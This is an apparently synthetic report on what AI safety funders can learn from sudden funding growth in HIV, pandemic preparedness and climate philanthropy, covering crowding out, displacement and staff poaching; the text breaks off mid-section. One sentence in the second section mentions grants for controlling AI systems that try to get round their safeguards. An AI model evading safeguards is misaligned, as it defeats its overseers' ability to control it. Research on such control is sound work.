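# Lessons for AI safety philanthropy from sudden funding growth in HIV, pandemic preparedness and climate

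## How money arrived in HIV, pandemic preparedness and climate

In a funding surge, a cause's funding grows much faster than it did before, and the growth comes from a few new or newly willing donors. HIV programmes in poorer countries had a surge from about 2000. Pandemic preparedness has had several, each after an outbreak or an attack. Climate philanthropy had one in the years after 2007 and a much bigger one from 2020. The new money paid for work that nobody could afford before. It could also change what other donors spent, where trained people worked and which problems a field took up, and AI safety funders now study the older causes because of these side effects.

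That younger cause is AI safety, which covers research, policy work and advocacy meant to prevent severe harm from advanced AI systems. The grantmaker Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, describes its grants in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025). They have paid for tests of whether a model could help someone make a pathogen or break into a computer, methods of controlling a system that tries to get round its safeguards, think-tank studies of chip security, and courses that bring newcomers into the field. Coefficient Giving put climate philanthropy in 2023 at about twenty times the size of AI safety philanthropy in 2024. Funders now expect large gifts to AI safety from people who own shares in the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI. The field has little experience with funding at that scale, while HIV has more than twenty years of it on record.

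### HIV

Drug combinations that could keep people with HIV alive came into use in rich countries in 1996. Most people who needed them lived in sub-Saharan Africa, where neither patients nor health ministries could afford them. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria opened in 2002 to collect money from governments and private donors and give grants to countries that apply. A year later, the United States founded the President's Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief (PEPFAR) and promised $15 billion over five years. *Financing Global Health 2025* (2025), a report by the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington, notes that both major American parties backed PEPFAR, which aimed to reverse the epidemic in African and Caribbean countries.

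IHME, which keeps the standard accounts of this money, calls it "development assistance for health". The term covers funding from governments, development banks and foundations to improve and maintain health in low- and middle-income countries. *Spending on health and HIV/AIDS*, a study of 188 countries, reports that the total grew from $7.6 billion in 1990 to $12.0 billion in 2000, or 4.8% a year, and then by 11.2% a year from 2000 to 2010. The faster rate doubles a sum in about six and a half years, compared with about fifteen at the slower one. Money for HIV, tuberculosis and malaria grew fastest of all in that decade, according to *Evolution and patterns of global health financing 1995–2014*.

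HIV received roughly a quarter to a third of donors' health spending in the 2000s, depending on what one counts and over which years. Apeagyei, Bisignano and colleagues (2025), in *Tracking development assistance for health, 1990–2030*, put its share for the decade at 24%, or $68.0 billion of $282.1 billion, compared with 14% for newborn and child health and 18% for the general strengthening of health systems. *The funding landscape for HIV in Asia and the Pacific* cites a higher World Health Organization figure of 32% for 2002 to 2006. The two figures differ partly because the WHO's covers only official aid (from governments and the institutions they fund) and leaves out 2000 and 2001, before the Global Fund existed.

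*‘Show me the money’*, an analysis of US health aid, reports that HIV funding in Uganda and Ethiopia in 2003 and 2004 was larger than the government's annual health budget. About 1.4% of Ethiopians had HIV at the time. Rwanda received $47 million for HIV and $18 million for malaria, although malaria was then the country's leading cause of illness and death.

A health minister could not simply move the money to malaria, because most of it came with an earmark, a donor's rule that a set share must go to a named use, in this case HIV. Much of it also ran through vertical programmes, which have their own staff, supplies and reporting for one disease, separate from the clinics and budgets that serve everyone else. *Exploring perceived effects from loss of PEPFAR support for outreach*, a study of Kenya and Uganda, reports that donors paid for HIV outreach that operated alongside the local health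 system, and that governments rarely included its costs in their own budgets. This arrangement appeals to donors in a hurry because they can start work without waiting for a weak ministry to improve, and they can count their own results.

The fast growth lasted until about 2010. The Global Fund has no tax base or endowment, so every few years it asks donors to pledge money for the next period, in a round called a replenishment. In 2010 it said it needed $20 billion and received pledges of $11.7 billion, according to *The HIV/AIDS epidemic in sub-Saharan Africa*. PEPFAR, which then supported at least half of all the people on HIV treatment in developing countries, was in its third year of flat funding. Long-standing US law also capped American contributions at 33% of the Global Fund's total, so the timing and size of other donors' payments affected the American one.

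Funding then plateaued for about fifteen years. *Donor Government Funding for HIV in Low- and Middle-Income Countries in 2025*, from the American health-policy organisation KFF, reports that donor governments paid out $5.0 billion in 2007, $8.3 billion in 2024 and, after American cuts, $6.2 billion in 2025. The steady total hid a change in who was paying. Between 2011 and 2025, funding from governments other than the United States fell from $3.2 billion to $1.6 billion, and the American share rose from 59% to 74%.

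The surge in HIV funding began with foreign money, but over time the recipient countries came to pay the larger share. UNAIDS (2026), the United Nations programme on HIV, finds that $17.6 billion was available for HIV from all sources in low- and middle-income countries in 2025, and that 59% of it came from those countries themselves. Their own spending had risen by 38% since 2010. The share they paid varied widely, however, and foreign donors still covered 83% of HIV prevention in sub-Saharan Africa in 2024.

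### Pandemic preparedness

Pandemic preparedness means the laboratories, disease surveillance, trained staff, stockpiles and research that let a country notice an outbreak early and contain it. Funding for it has come in bursts, and in the United States each burst followed an identifiable event.

In the autumn of 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American politicians and newsrooms, and five people died. Congress responded with large sums for biodefence, which is protection against deliberate attack with germs. In 2004 it created Project BioShield, which set aside $5.6 billion over ten years to buy vaccines and drugs that had almost no other buyers. In November 2005, as the H5N1 strain of bird flu spread beyond Asia, President George W. Bush asked Congress for $7.1 billion. When the H1N1 strain of influenza spread worldwide in 2009, Congress made about $7.7 billion available,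 much of it to be spent only if needed. In December 2014, with Ebola killing thousands of people in West Africa, it approved about $5.4 billion more. Most of these were emergency sums on top of the ordinary budget, so Congress had no obligation to renew them the following year.

People now call this pattern "panic and neglect". The phrase became prominent through the International Working Group on Financing Preparedness, a group of experts that the World Bank convened in November 2016, and its report, *From Panic and Neglect to Investing in Health Security* (2017). Peter Sands, who chaired the group, explains the cycle in the preface. Governments accept the case for spending while an outbreak is fresh, put it aside as the memory fades, and take it up again when the next outbreak comes. Sands adds that the cycle is hard to break because, with preparedness, "the mark of success is that nothing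 happens". A minister who pays for a surveillance network has no event to point to, and competes for money with colleagues who can open a hospital.

The panic half of the cycle does have lasting results. In the year before the report, the World Health Organization had created a programme for health emergencies, donors had launched the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations to develop vaccines in advance, and the World Bank had set up an insurance-like fund for outbreaks. Many countries had also let outside experts grade their preparedness for outbreaks. Sands worried that governments would lose interest if they wrote detailed plans after the grading and then found no money for them. The World Bank titled its launch statement *After Ebola and Zika, Most Countries Still Not Prepared for a Pandemic* (2017).

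COVID-19 arrived less than three years later and brought the largest surge in funding. Health aid had barely changed between 2011 and 2019, when it was $40.6 billion according to *Reflections on 40 Years of AIDS*. It then rose to a peak of $80.3 billion in 2021, Apeagyei and colleagues estimate, and fell to $49.6 billion by 2024. Think Global Health's *The State of Global Health Funding* (2026), by IHME researchers, reports further drops of 12% in 2025 and 5% in 2026.

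These totals are a poor measure of preparedness, though. They include all health aid, including aid for HIV. Most of what donors added between 2020 and 2022 was for the COVID emergency, such as vaccine doses, rather than for long-term preparedness, such as laboratories that can detect new viruses. Some of the COVID money was not new, because donors repurposed funds meant for other work. The totals also exclude what rich countries spend at home, which is where most American biodefence money went. Nobody has a clean data series on preparedness funding comparable to KFF's for HIV, which suggests that preparedness has had little steady attention.

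### Climate philanthropy

In 2007 a group of American foundations published *Design to Win*, a strategy they had commissioned from a consultancy. To prevent the most emissions with a limited amount of donated money, *Design to Win* recommended concentrating on the countries and sectors that emit most, such as power stations, vehicles and buildings in the United States, Europe, China and India, and spending the money on changing policy there. Although a foundation cannot pay for a country's power stations, it can pay for the lawyers, engineers and campaigners who argue over the rules for building them.

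The foundations then created ClimateWorks, which opened in 2008, to carry out the strategy. The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation alone pledged about $500 million to it over five years. ClimateWorks passed much of its money to regional groups that either chose which work to fund or did the work themselves. Giving money to an intermediary that picks the final recipients is called regranting. A few donors who agreed on one plan set the direction for a large part of a small field.

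The second surge had more donors and far more money. In February 2020 Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, announced the $10 billion Bezos Earth Fund on Instagram, and in November he named its first sixteen recipients, who shared $791 million. Devex's *Climate change philanthropy is rising but not quickly enough* reported that total giving to climate mitigation (cutting emissions, not adapting to a warmer world) rose by 14% from 2019 to 2020. Giving rose much more in 2021. Foundation grants grew from an estimated $1.7 billion in 2019 to roughly $4.8 billion in 2023, according to figures in ClimateWorks Foundation's *Funding trends 2024* (2024).

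ClimateWorks funds climate work and now also tracks the field's funding. Its latest report, *Funding trends 2026* (2026), estimates that foundations and individuals gave between $11.7 billion and $18.4 billion to climate mitigation in 2024. The range is very wide, presumably mostly because rich people's private gifts may leave no public trace, whereas foundations generally publish their grants. Even after the growth, climate mitigation received only about 2.1% of philanthropic giving worldwide, the first time its share had passed 2%. Much of the money stayed in the United States and Europe.

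The climate surge that matters for AI safety is the philanthropic one, but two much larger flows are also called climate money. The first is government climate finance. Rich countries promised in 2009 to mobilise $100 billion a year for poorer ones by 2020, and they support international funds that hold replenishments like the Global Fund's. One of these, the Global Environment Facility, raised $3.9 billion in April 2026, its lowest round in twenty years, as NRDC's *Midway Through a Tumultuous 2026* (2026) notes. The second is investment by companies and households that build wind farms or buy electric cars and expect a return. Philanthropic funding is tiny beside this investment, which philanthropists try to steer and which runs to well over a trillion dollars a year.

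### Public money and private money

The table shows the funding surges in all three causes. The HIV figures are in nominal dollars, while the 2021 and 2024 health aid figures are in 2023 dollars, so the table is more useful for seeing how each surge developed than for comparing the surges with each other.

| Cause and measure | Years of growth | Main donors | Before, or earliest figure | Peak, or last year before a fall | Latest figure |
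|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV: donor governments' payments, in KFF's count | About 2002 to 2010 | United States, directly and through the Global Fund; European governments | $5.0bn (2007, with the surge under way) | $8.3bn (2024) | $6.2bn (2025) |
| Pandemics: all health aid, with COVID-19 as the latest wave | 2020 to 2021; earlier waves after 2001, 2005, 2009 and 2014 | Governments, development banks, Gates Foundation | $40.6bn (2019) | $80.3bn (2021) | $49.6bn (2024), then falls of 12% and 5% |
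| Climate: foundation grants for mitigation | From 2007, and faster from 2020 | Hewlett and other US foundations; later the Bezos Earth Fund | $1.7bn (2019) | No fall so far | $4.8bn (2023) |
| Climate: all giving for mitigation, in ClimateWorks Foundation's estimate | As above | As above, with individual donors | $9–15bn (2023) | No fall so far | $11.7–18.4bn (2024) |

Governments supplied most of the money in two of these three surges, and private donors did not cause either one. Recipient countries' own spending and donor governments' payments made up roughly nine-tenths of HIV funding in 2025. Private donors matter more in health aid as a whole, where the Gates Foundation is now the second-largest single source after the United States.

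Legislatures approve public aid for a stated purpose, usually for a year at a time. Officials then have to commit the money and pay it out, and each step can fail separately. In 2025 American payments for HIV fell by $2.1 billion although Congress had kept its HIV budget steady. By contrast, a philanthropist can commit $10 billion in an afternoon, change its purpose later and answer to no voters. The amount is limited by the donor's wealth, which for most of the new climate and AI donors depends on the share prices of a few companies.

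Recipients differ too. Much of the HIV money went to or through governments, which could cut their own health budgets when a donor stepped in. A recipient's freedom to shift its own money elsewhere is called fungibility, and much of the research on health aid is about it. An AI safety institute that depends on grants has much less money of its own to shift. HIV programmes also spend heavily on drugs and the people who hand them out, and can count the patients they treat. AI safety funding pays mostly for researchers and advocates, whose results are harder to count.

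Climate philanthropy is therefore the most similar to AI safety philanthropy. In both, private donors, a few of them dominant, pay experts and campaigners to influence much larger forces. But climate also has the thinnest evidence. HIV has better evidence, including household surveys, national accounts and twenty-year data series, but it resembles AI safety least. A finding from HIV can show that an effect is real and roughly how large it was there. Whether to expect the same effect in AI safety depends on the mechanism behind it, so each effect needs its own argument.

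## When new money replaces other money

If a donor gives a country $100 million for health, total health spending there may rise by much less, because other funders can then spend less on health than they otherwise would have. This is called crowding out. The opposite effect, when new money leads other funders to spend more on the same purpose, is called crowding in. Researchers have disagreed since 2010 about how much health aid crowds out governments' own health spending, with estimates ranging from almost nothing to more than the full amount of the aid.

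### How a grant frees other money

Suppose a health ministry buys HIV drugs out of its own budget, and a donor offers to buy them instead. An auditor could trace every donated dollar to drugs, but the ministry no longer needs the money it used to spend on them. Finance ministry officials notice that health has a rich new donor and schools have none, so the next year they give health a little less. Earmarking the donation for drugs does not prevent this, because an earmark restricts only the donor's money.

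Other donors can react in the same way. The staff of a foundation that has been paying for clinics might see a large programme arrive, conclude in good faith that the need is met, and move their grant to another country or disease. The money may do as much good there, but it no longer adds to the clinic funding that the programme's donor wanted to increase.

Suppose a country receives A in health aid each year, and its government cuts its own health spending by cA, where c is a fraction. Total health spending then rises by (1 − c)A while the aid lasts. If the government restores rA of its own spending when the aid stops, its spending ends up (c − r)A below where it started. The table shows the results for a government that spent $200 million a year before the aid and receives $100 million a year in aid, with c = 0.5.

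| Stage | Aid | Government's own spending | Total | Change from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the surge | $0 | $200m | $200m | none |
| During the surge | $100m | $150m | $250m | +$50m |
| After it, if r = 0 | $0 | $150m | $150m | −$50m |
| After it, if r = 0.5 | $0 | $200m | $200m | none |

With r = 0, the country gains $50 million a year during the surge and loses $50 million a year after it. Over five years of each, the gains and losses would be equal in dollars, but the later losses would still hurt patients, because someone who starts HIV treatment in the third year still needs the drugs in the eighth. Real budgets tend to grow over time, so in practice the loss is relative to what the government would otherwise have spent.

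### How much governments cut back

The best-known estimate of c comes from *Public financing of health in developing countries* (Lu, Schneider and colleagues, 2010), which covers 111 countries from 1995 to 2006. Government accounts usually mix aid with tax money, so the paper takes each government's total health spending and subtracts the aid that donors reported giving it. It then tests whether the remainder, as a share of national income, changed with aid, after allowing for income per person, the size of government, HIV prevalence and debt relief.

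For each dollar of aid to a government, the government's own health spending was 46 cents lower in data from the World Health Organization (WHO) and 43 cents lower in data from the International Monetary Fund (IMF). When Lu and colleagues adjusted for the fact that each year's budget builds on the last, the figures rose to $1.14 and $1.01. Taken literally, a figure above $1 means that aid reduced total health spending. But the standard error on the $1.14 is 27 cents, so the true value could easily be below a dollar. In sub-Saharan Africa, where the HIV epidemic was worst, the unadjusted figures were lower, at 26 cents (WHO) and 34 cents (IMF).

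Even at the low end, c = 0.43, a donor has to give about $1.75 in aid to add $1 to health spending. An international task force was then asking for $30 billion to save the lives of mothers and children. Lu and colleagues calculated that it would need at least $53 billion if the money went through governments.

Governments' own health spending in developing countries roughly doubled over the period, and in the low-income countries of sub-Saharan Africa it was still at least twice as large as the aid those governments received. But the share of government spending that went to health fell in much of Africa. In eastern Africa, one of the two regions whose governments had received the most health aid, that share fell by 12% in the WHO data and 24% in the IMF data between 1999–2002 and 2003–2006.

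By contrast, each dollar of aid to non-governmental organisations (NGOs) and other private bodies was associated with an increase of between 58 cents and $1.72 in the government's own health spending. Lu and colleagues had no evidence to explain this. A government might need to hire nurses and open clinics before it can use an NGO's drugs. Part of the result could also be an accounting error. If a government's books include some aid that donors recorded as going to NGOs, the subtraction misses it, so it is counted as the government's own money.

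The data were poor enough to make such errors likely. Countries had not reported 35% of the WHO figures the study needed, or 44% of those for low-income countries. Lu and colleagues filled the gaps with statistical estimates. Countries' reports to the WHO and the IMF should have been nearly identical, but their correlation was only 0.65. Donors paid out $19 billion in health aid in 2006, but the study could trace only $5.7 billion of it to particular countries.

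In May 2012 two Stanford researchers, Rajaie Batniji and Eran Bendavid, published a reanalysis in *PLoS Medicine* which concluded that outliers and questionable data had produced Lu and colleagues' result. They withdrew it the following month. Batniji and Bendavid (2012) explain in *Retraction* that they had meant to use fixed effects, which compare each country with itself over time so that lasting differences between countries cannot distort the answer, but their published table came from a regression without them. When they included fixed effects, the effect was similar in size and significance to the original one. They also withdrew the statement that outliers drove the trend, so their essay no longer counts as evidence against Lu and colleagues.

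A different objection has held up better. Van de Sijpe (2013), in *Is Foreign Aid Fungible?*, distinguishes aid recorded in a government's budget from aid that is not. Suppose a government spends $100 million of its own money on health, and a donor builds a $20 million hospital, paying the contractors directly. The government's books still show $100 million. A researcher who wrongly assumes that this total includes the $20 million will subtract it and conclude that the government spent only $80 million of its own money. The aid will then appear to have crowded out government money dollar for dollar, although the government cut nothing.

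Van de Sijpe used data on education and health aid from 1990 to 2004, with technical cooperation (experts and training that donors provide directly) as a proxy for aid outside the government's budget. Technical cooperation crowded out little or none of the government's own spending. In a fixed-effects model, aid inside the budget raised government spending in the sector roughly one for one, which would also mean no crowding out. But the estimate for aid inside the budget was too imprecise to be much use in a model that, like Lu and colleagues', allowed each year's budget to depend on the last.

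The two sides therefore disagree less than they first appear to. Neither finds that aid outside the government's budget crowds out government money. They differ over aid inside the budget, where Van de Sijpe's estimates are less stable. In *The fungibility of health aid*, Dieleman, Graves and Hanlon accept the distinction but think Van de Sijpe overstated the conclusions. They added 23 countries and four years to the original data, used two methods that address the recording problem, and still found significant crowding out from aid to governments.

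The newest large study, *Aid, debt, International Monetary Fund conditionalities and domestic health financing* (Federspiel and Borghi, 2026), supports a smaller effect. Across 105 countries from 2005 to 2019, health aid through the public sector was associated with modest reductions in the government's own health spending. Several of the earlier studies it reviews found crowding out only when the aid went through the government. This fits the mechanism, because officials can offset only aid they can anticipate.

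Federspiel and Borghi also found that both kinds of aid appeared to reduce patients' out-of-pocket spending. This is a form of crowding out that most donors would welcome. If a clinic stops charging for a blood test because a donor covers the cost, poor households no longer have to pay for it, even though total spending hasn't risen.

Similarly, whether crowding out by governments does harm depends on what they buy with the freed money, which almost nobody knows. Murray, Dieleman and colleagues (2013) defend the finding that crowding out happens on average in *More Data and Appropriate Statistical Methods Needed*, but point out that the IMF publishes a breakdown of government spending by sector for very few countries. The money could have gone to schools or to the army. After their retraction, Batniji and Bendavid (2013) argued in *Considerations in Assessing the Evidence and Implications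 of Aid Displacement* that the main question should be how governments use the freed money. They cite one analysis, covering aid for all purposes, in which money that stayed in its intended sector did no more to raise economic growth or reduce infant mortality than money that moved to other sectors.

They also doubt that one value of c fits every country. In Lu and colleagues' data, some governments cut their health spending as aid rose while others raised it, and a separate study of Rwanda, Honduras and Thailand suggested that all three spent more of their own money on HIV as donors did. Batniji and Bendavid suspect that the design of the aid matters, because a government can stop buying something that donors start to fund, but has less to cut when aid extends a programme. Partial crowding out is also normal in rich countries. When the American federal government gives money to states, or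 states give it to towns, the recipients redirect between 10 and 75 cents of each dollar.

All of these estimates rest on correlations between aid and health budgets, neither of which varies at random. When a drought or a fall in export prices hits a country, its government may cut the health budget and donors may then send more aid. The aid would appear to have caused the cut, even though the cut came first. Fixed effects do not solve this problem because they remove only constant differences between countries. *Do changes in development assistance for health crowd out domestic investment* (Patenaude, 2019) makes this criticism of much of the earlier research, including studies that looked for an outside factor that changes aid without otherwise affecting health budgets. Most of the factors those studies found were only weakly related to aid.

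Aid through governments probably crowds out some of their own health spending. Setting c = 0.5 is reasonable for an example, but not for a forecast about any one country.

### When the aid stops

The loss after a surge depends on r as well as c, and the evidence on r is much weaker. Lu and colleagues assumed that the effect is symmetrical, so that a government that cuts its own spending by 46 cents when it receives a dollar of aid restores 46 cents when it loses that dollar. They thought this assumption mattered little because aid to most of the countries they studied was rising. Their estimate is therefore not evidence of how governments respond when aid falls.

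Dieleman and Hanlon (2013), in *Measuring the displacement and replacement of government health expenditure*, estimated the effects of rises and falls in aid separately, using data from 119 countries over 16 years. When aid to a government rose by $1 from one year to the next, the government's own health spending fell by 62 cents, with a 90% confidence interval from 15 cents to $1.09. When aid fell, they detected no effect on that spending.

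The interval for falling aid runs from −$0.67 to $1.17, so governments may have replaced none of the lost aid or most of it. The result therefore doesn't establish that r = 0, as the worked example assumes. Falls in aid were fairly rare during those years and often small, so the study had little data on them. The American cuts of 2025 may eventually give a better estimate, since they were large and were caused by decisions in Washington rather than by the recipients' budgets.

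The table applies several estimates of c to the same $100 million, under the pessimistic assumption that governments restore nothing. The lowest estimate is an older one for low-income countries by Farag and colleagues, which Batniji and Bendavid cite.

| Estimate | c | Effect on total health spending during the surge | Loss after it, if r = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farag and colleagues, low-income countries | 0.14 | +$86m | $14m |
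| Lu and colleagues, IMF data | 0.43 | +$57m | $43m |
| Dieleman and Hanlon, rising aid | 0.62 | +$38m | $62m |
| Lu and colleagues, WHO data, adjusted | 1.14 | −$14m | $114m |

If governments cut their own health spending when aid rises and don't restore it when aid falls, unsteady aid does more damage than steady aid, because each rise brings another cut and governments never reverse the earlier ones. In a simulation, Dieleman and Hanlon estimated that irregular payments had reduced total government health spending by $96.9 billion, with an interval from $0.5 billion to $212.4 billion. The bottom of that range is close to zero, so the estimate is better evidence that spending fell than of how much it fell. Still, a donor who plans to leave has some reason to prefer ten years of moderate grants to three years of very large ones.

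### Whether HIV money came from other diseases

Crowding out happens when new money replaces other people's spending on the same purpose. A funding surge can also pull money away from other causes. This is displacement, though many health economists also use that word for crowding out. As HIV came to dominate health aid in the 2000s, people who worked on malaria, family planning or basic clinics suspected that HIV funding was growing at the expense of their own.

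To test whether HIV funding had displaced other health aid, Jeremy Shiffman sorted donors' commitments into categories in a 2008 study and tracked each category over time. According to the Center for Global Development's summary, HIV's share of health aid rose from about 5% in 1992–93 to about 30% in 2003–05. Total health aid quadrupled over the same period, from $2.7 billion to $11.1 billion. By those figures, aid for everything other than HIV roughly tripled, from about $2.6 billion to $7.8 billion. Aid for other infectious diseases and for health systems grew, but more slowly than aid for HIV.

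Family planning was the exception. *Investment in HIV/AIDS programs*, a review of how HIV money affected health systems, reports that donors' support for population and reproductive health was $890 million in 1992 and $887 million in 2005, after adjusting for inflation. The total quadrupled over those thirteen years, so the field's share fell by about three-quarters, even if donors took no money away from it.

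In 2009 Shiffman, Berlan and Hafner extended the analysis to 2007. *Is the backlash against AIDS-specific funding justified?* (Allan, 2010) reports their finding that HIV's share had grown from 5.5% in 1998 to almost half, while the share for strengthening health systems fell from 62.3% to 23.9%. Shares have to add up to 100%, so a large rise in HIV's share forces the others down even if it displaces no money. Total aid had to grow about 2.6 times for health systems to receive the same number of dollars from their smaller share. Lu and colleagues put its growth at about 2.4 times between 1995 and 2006. The years and databases do not match exactly, but the comparison suggests that money for health systems stagnated rather than collapsed.

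Even the shares are uncertain. *How HIV/AIDS scale-up has impacted on non-HIV priority services in Zambia* notes that HIV received either 23% or 47% of health aid in 2007, depending on the data source. Allan adds that Shiffman, Berlan and Hafner classified each grant only by its main purpose. A grant for HIV treatment that also paid for a laboratory and a drug warehouse counted entirely as HIV money, so the fall in support for health systems looks bigger than it was.

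*‘Show me the money’* reports the same pattern in American aid, where the share for health systems fell from 34% in 2000 to 4% in 2007 but the dollar amount had no significant trend between 1995 and 2019. Most of the fall came between 2006 and 2007, when the share dropped from 25% to 4%. This looks more like a change in how officials classified grants than in what they paid for. Growth in total American health aid closely followed growth in HIV money, so most of the HIV money was probably additional. Congress created a new budget for HIV and left the old ones mostly unchanged.

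Reproductive health again did worse. Its share of American health aid fell from 48% in 1995, when the total was about $1.5 billion, to 2% in 2004. Even if the total had already reached its 2007 level of $8.3 billion, 2% would have been $166 million, compared with about $720 million in 1995. HIV funding may not have caused the fall. American politicians had fought over family-planning aid for decades, and President Bush restored restrictions on it in 2001.

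Spending tables like these can show whether another cause lost dollars, but not what it would have received without the HIV surge. The same totals fit two explanations. AIDS activists may have persuaded legislators to care about health in poor countries generally, in which case malaria and tuberculosis also gained funding. Or legislators may have been ready to spend more on health anyway, in which case HIV took money that would have gone to clinics.

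In *Has HIV/AIDS displaced other health funding priorities?*, Lordan, Tang and Carmignani (2011) used a regression to try to get closer to causation. They tested, in 44 countries with HIV, malaria, tuberculosis and weak health services, whether a country that received more HIV aid then received less aid for other purposes. They measured aid in dollars, which avoids the problem with shares, and controlled for lasting differences between countries and worldwide changes from year to year. More HIV aid was associated with less aid for malaria and health systems, but they detected no effect on aid for tuberculosis. Tuberculosis often strikes people who have HIV, so donors may treat the two as one problem.

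The size of the malaria result is hard to believe. In an earlier version of the paper, Lordan and colleagues estimate that a 1% rise in a country's HIV aid led to an 11% fall in its malaria aid the next year. At that rate, a country whose HIV aid doubled would lose almost all its malaria aid within a year. HIV aid grew about that fast in many places in the 2000s, yet malaria aid was among the fastest-growing parts of health aid. Their estimate that aid for health systems fell by 0.09% for each 1% rise in HIV aid is more plausible. Both effects were smaller and no longer statistically significant in countries where at most 1% of adults had HIV.

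Their method is also poor at detecting displacement between countries. To test whether HIV money in one country reduced malaria funding in another, they included the HIV aid going to all other countries. In any given year, that sum is nearly the same for every country, so the controls for worldwide changes absorb almost all of it. If a donor had moved a tenth of its global malaria budget to HIV, evenly across countries, the regression would hardly have shown it. The finding of no displacement between countries is therefore weak evidence, and the spending tables, though crude, remain the better guide to what happened worldwide.

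Donors as a group seem to have mostly added HIV money to their other health aid, though support for health systems stagnated and support for family planning declined. Within individual countries, funding for one disease may still have displaced funding for another, since an aid agency's office in Lusaka works within a budget for Zambia. Budgets are little help in judging how HIV programmes affected the nurses and clinics that also treat other diseases.

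### Private donors

For a cause that depends on philanthropy, the important question is how other private donors react to new money, and there is very little evidence on this. In the health-aid studies, Lu and colleagues count grants from the Gates Foundation as aid, and Federspiel and Borghi add them to official aid, so both studies measure how governments respond to donors in general, not how one foundation responds to another.

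Donor governments other than the United States have halved their HIV funding since 2011, which is the closest thing in the HIV record to crowding out among donors. Crowding out could explain the decline, but so could a decade of tight European budgets and competing emergencies, and nobody has separated the two explanations.

The legal cap on American contributions to the Global Fund, by contrast, gave other donors a reason to contribute. Whenever the cap was binding, each additional $2 from others allowed another $1 from the United States. A government that gave less and expected the United States to cover the difference would also have reduced the American contribution. A private donor can set the same condition by offering to match what others give, but the offer has an effect only if the donor would really withhold the money when others don't give.

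Other foundations plainly did not cut back as a group after the Bezos Earth Fund became climate philanthropy's dominant newcomer in 2020. Annual foundation grants for cutting emissions were about $3.1 billion higher in 2023 than in 2019. Even if the fund had paid out a tenth of its $10 billion in 2023, all of it for cutting emissions, other foundations would still account for about $2 billion of the increase. But share prices and public alarm about the climate also rose in those years, so without the fund, other foundations might have given even more, or much less.

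There are good reasons to expect either reaction. A large donor's staff can check an organisation's work and finances, and smaller donors who trust them can give without repeating the checks. But a small donor may also see that an organisation has a new $50 million grant and reasonably decide that their $50,000 will do more good elsewhere. Managers can add to the loss of small donations if they stop seeking them once a large donor has arrived. Their supporters then gradually stop giving, and the organisation has to rebuild its donor base when the large grant ends. This would make r low for reasons unrelated to government budgets.

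To measure any of this, a researcher would have to follow the same organisations for several years before and after a very large gift and compare them with similar organisations that did not get one. Foundations publish enough about their grants to begin. Gifts from wealthy individuals, which make up much of climate philanthropy, would be harder to track.

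## Competition for staff and effects on nearby work

A donor can double an HIV programme's budget in a year, but a doctor takes years to train and an experienced health manager takes longer. A programme that grows quickly therefore has to hire people away from other jobs, usually in closely related work, by offering higher pay or better conditions. Some of the new money then pays the same people more to do similar work, and the clinics they leave struggle to replace them. Better pay should eventually persuade more people to train, but that may take a decade.

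When HIV money arrived, health services in much of Africa had almost no spare staff. In Malawi in 2004, the public health system had filled only 36% of its 6,084 nursing posts and 5% of its posts for medical specialists, according to *An economic perspective on Malawi's medical "brain drain"*. It employed 156 doctors, more than half of them in central hospitals, and some districts had none. Mozambique had about four doctors for every 100,000 people in 2010.

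Public pay was also low. *Purchasing power of civil servant health workers in Mozambique* cites a fall in doctors' monthly salaries from $350 to $110 between 1991 and 1996, and in nurses' from $110 to less than $40. The health ministry could not easily compete with donors' offers because the IMF had capped the government's wage bill, and the caps did not apply to projects that paid their own staff. *Evaluation of the partnership between international non-governmental organizations and the State* notes that the IMF was reluctant to lift the caps unless the government could show how it would sustain the cost.

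### Doctors in Mozambique

Funding for vertical programmes in Mozambique rose from $75 million in 2003 to $300 million in 2008, and most of it went through NGOs. Sherr, Mussa and colleagues (2012), in *Brain Drain and Health Workforce Distortions in Mozambique*, traced 723 doctors who had qualified between 1980 and 2006, by their estimate over 97% of the Mozambicans who did. The country had no central register, so they worked from graduation lists, asked doctors where their classmates were, and checked the answers with the ministry's personnel offices and other employers. They did this in the spring of 2008 and again in July 2010.

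| Where doctors outside the public sector worked | 2008 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| NGOs in Mozambique | 41 | 75 |
| Donor agencies in Mozambique | 21 | 24 |
| Private sector in Mozambique | 12 | 14 |
| Abroad | 61 | 68 |
| Total | 135 | 181 |

By 2010 a quarter of the doctors had left the public sector, and more of them had moved to another employer in Mozambique than had emigrated. The number who had left for other work in the country rose by 39 between 2008 and 2010, and NGOs accounted for most of the increase. Organisations funded mainly by PEPFAR employed 34 of these doctors in 2008 and 66 in 2010, an increase of 32.

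The health service also lost some of the doctors it needed most. More than a third of the doctors who had moved to other employers in Mozambique had once held senior public posts, such as national programme director or provincial chief medical officer. Among those who had qualified before 2003, 48% of doctors with public health training had left the public sector, compared with 13% of clinical specialists. Specialists got a higher basic salary and could treat private patients in the evening. Most doctors with public health training had neither advantage, and NGOs needed their knowledge of how the ministry worked.

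Whether these moves harmed patients is less clear. Most of the NGOs were there to support the public health service, so a doctor who joined one might still have worked on the same problems, perhaps with a better budget. But Sherr and colleagues say that the ministry was constantly replacing senior managers with junior ones, and that posts often stood empty in between. Nearly all the health managers interviewed for *Vertical funding, non-governmental organizations, and health system strengthening* considered the loss of staff the worst problem with vertical funding, and one provincial director said of NGOs that "they steal almost all human resources we have".

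The study has no count from before the surge, no comparison country and no data on earnings. Doctors also tend to leave public service as their careers advance, with or without PEPFAR. But among those who qualified in the 1990s, the number outside the public sector rose from 60 to 90 in 26 months, which is probably too fast for ordinary career changes to explain. Some of these doctors might have emigrated if NGOs had not hired them, but probably only a few, since just seven doctors left the public sector for jobs abroad between the two counts.

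### Care for mothers and children

If HIV programmes took staff from general clinics, we would expect other patients to have received worse care. *The Impact of the AIDS Pandemic on Health Services in Africa* (Case and Paxson 2009, published in *Demography* in 2011) might seem to support critics of HIV funding. Case and Paxson combined 41 household surveys from 14 countries, in which women with children born between 1988 and 2005 reported the care they had received in pregnancy and childbirth and whether their children were vaccinated. They then tested whether care had deteriorated more in regions where HIV had spread further.

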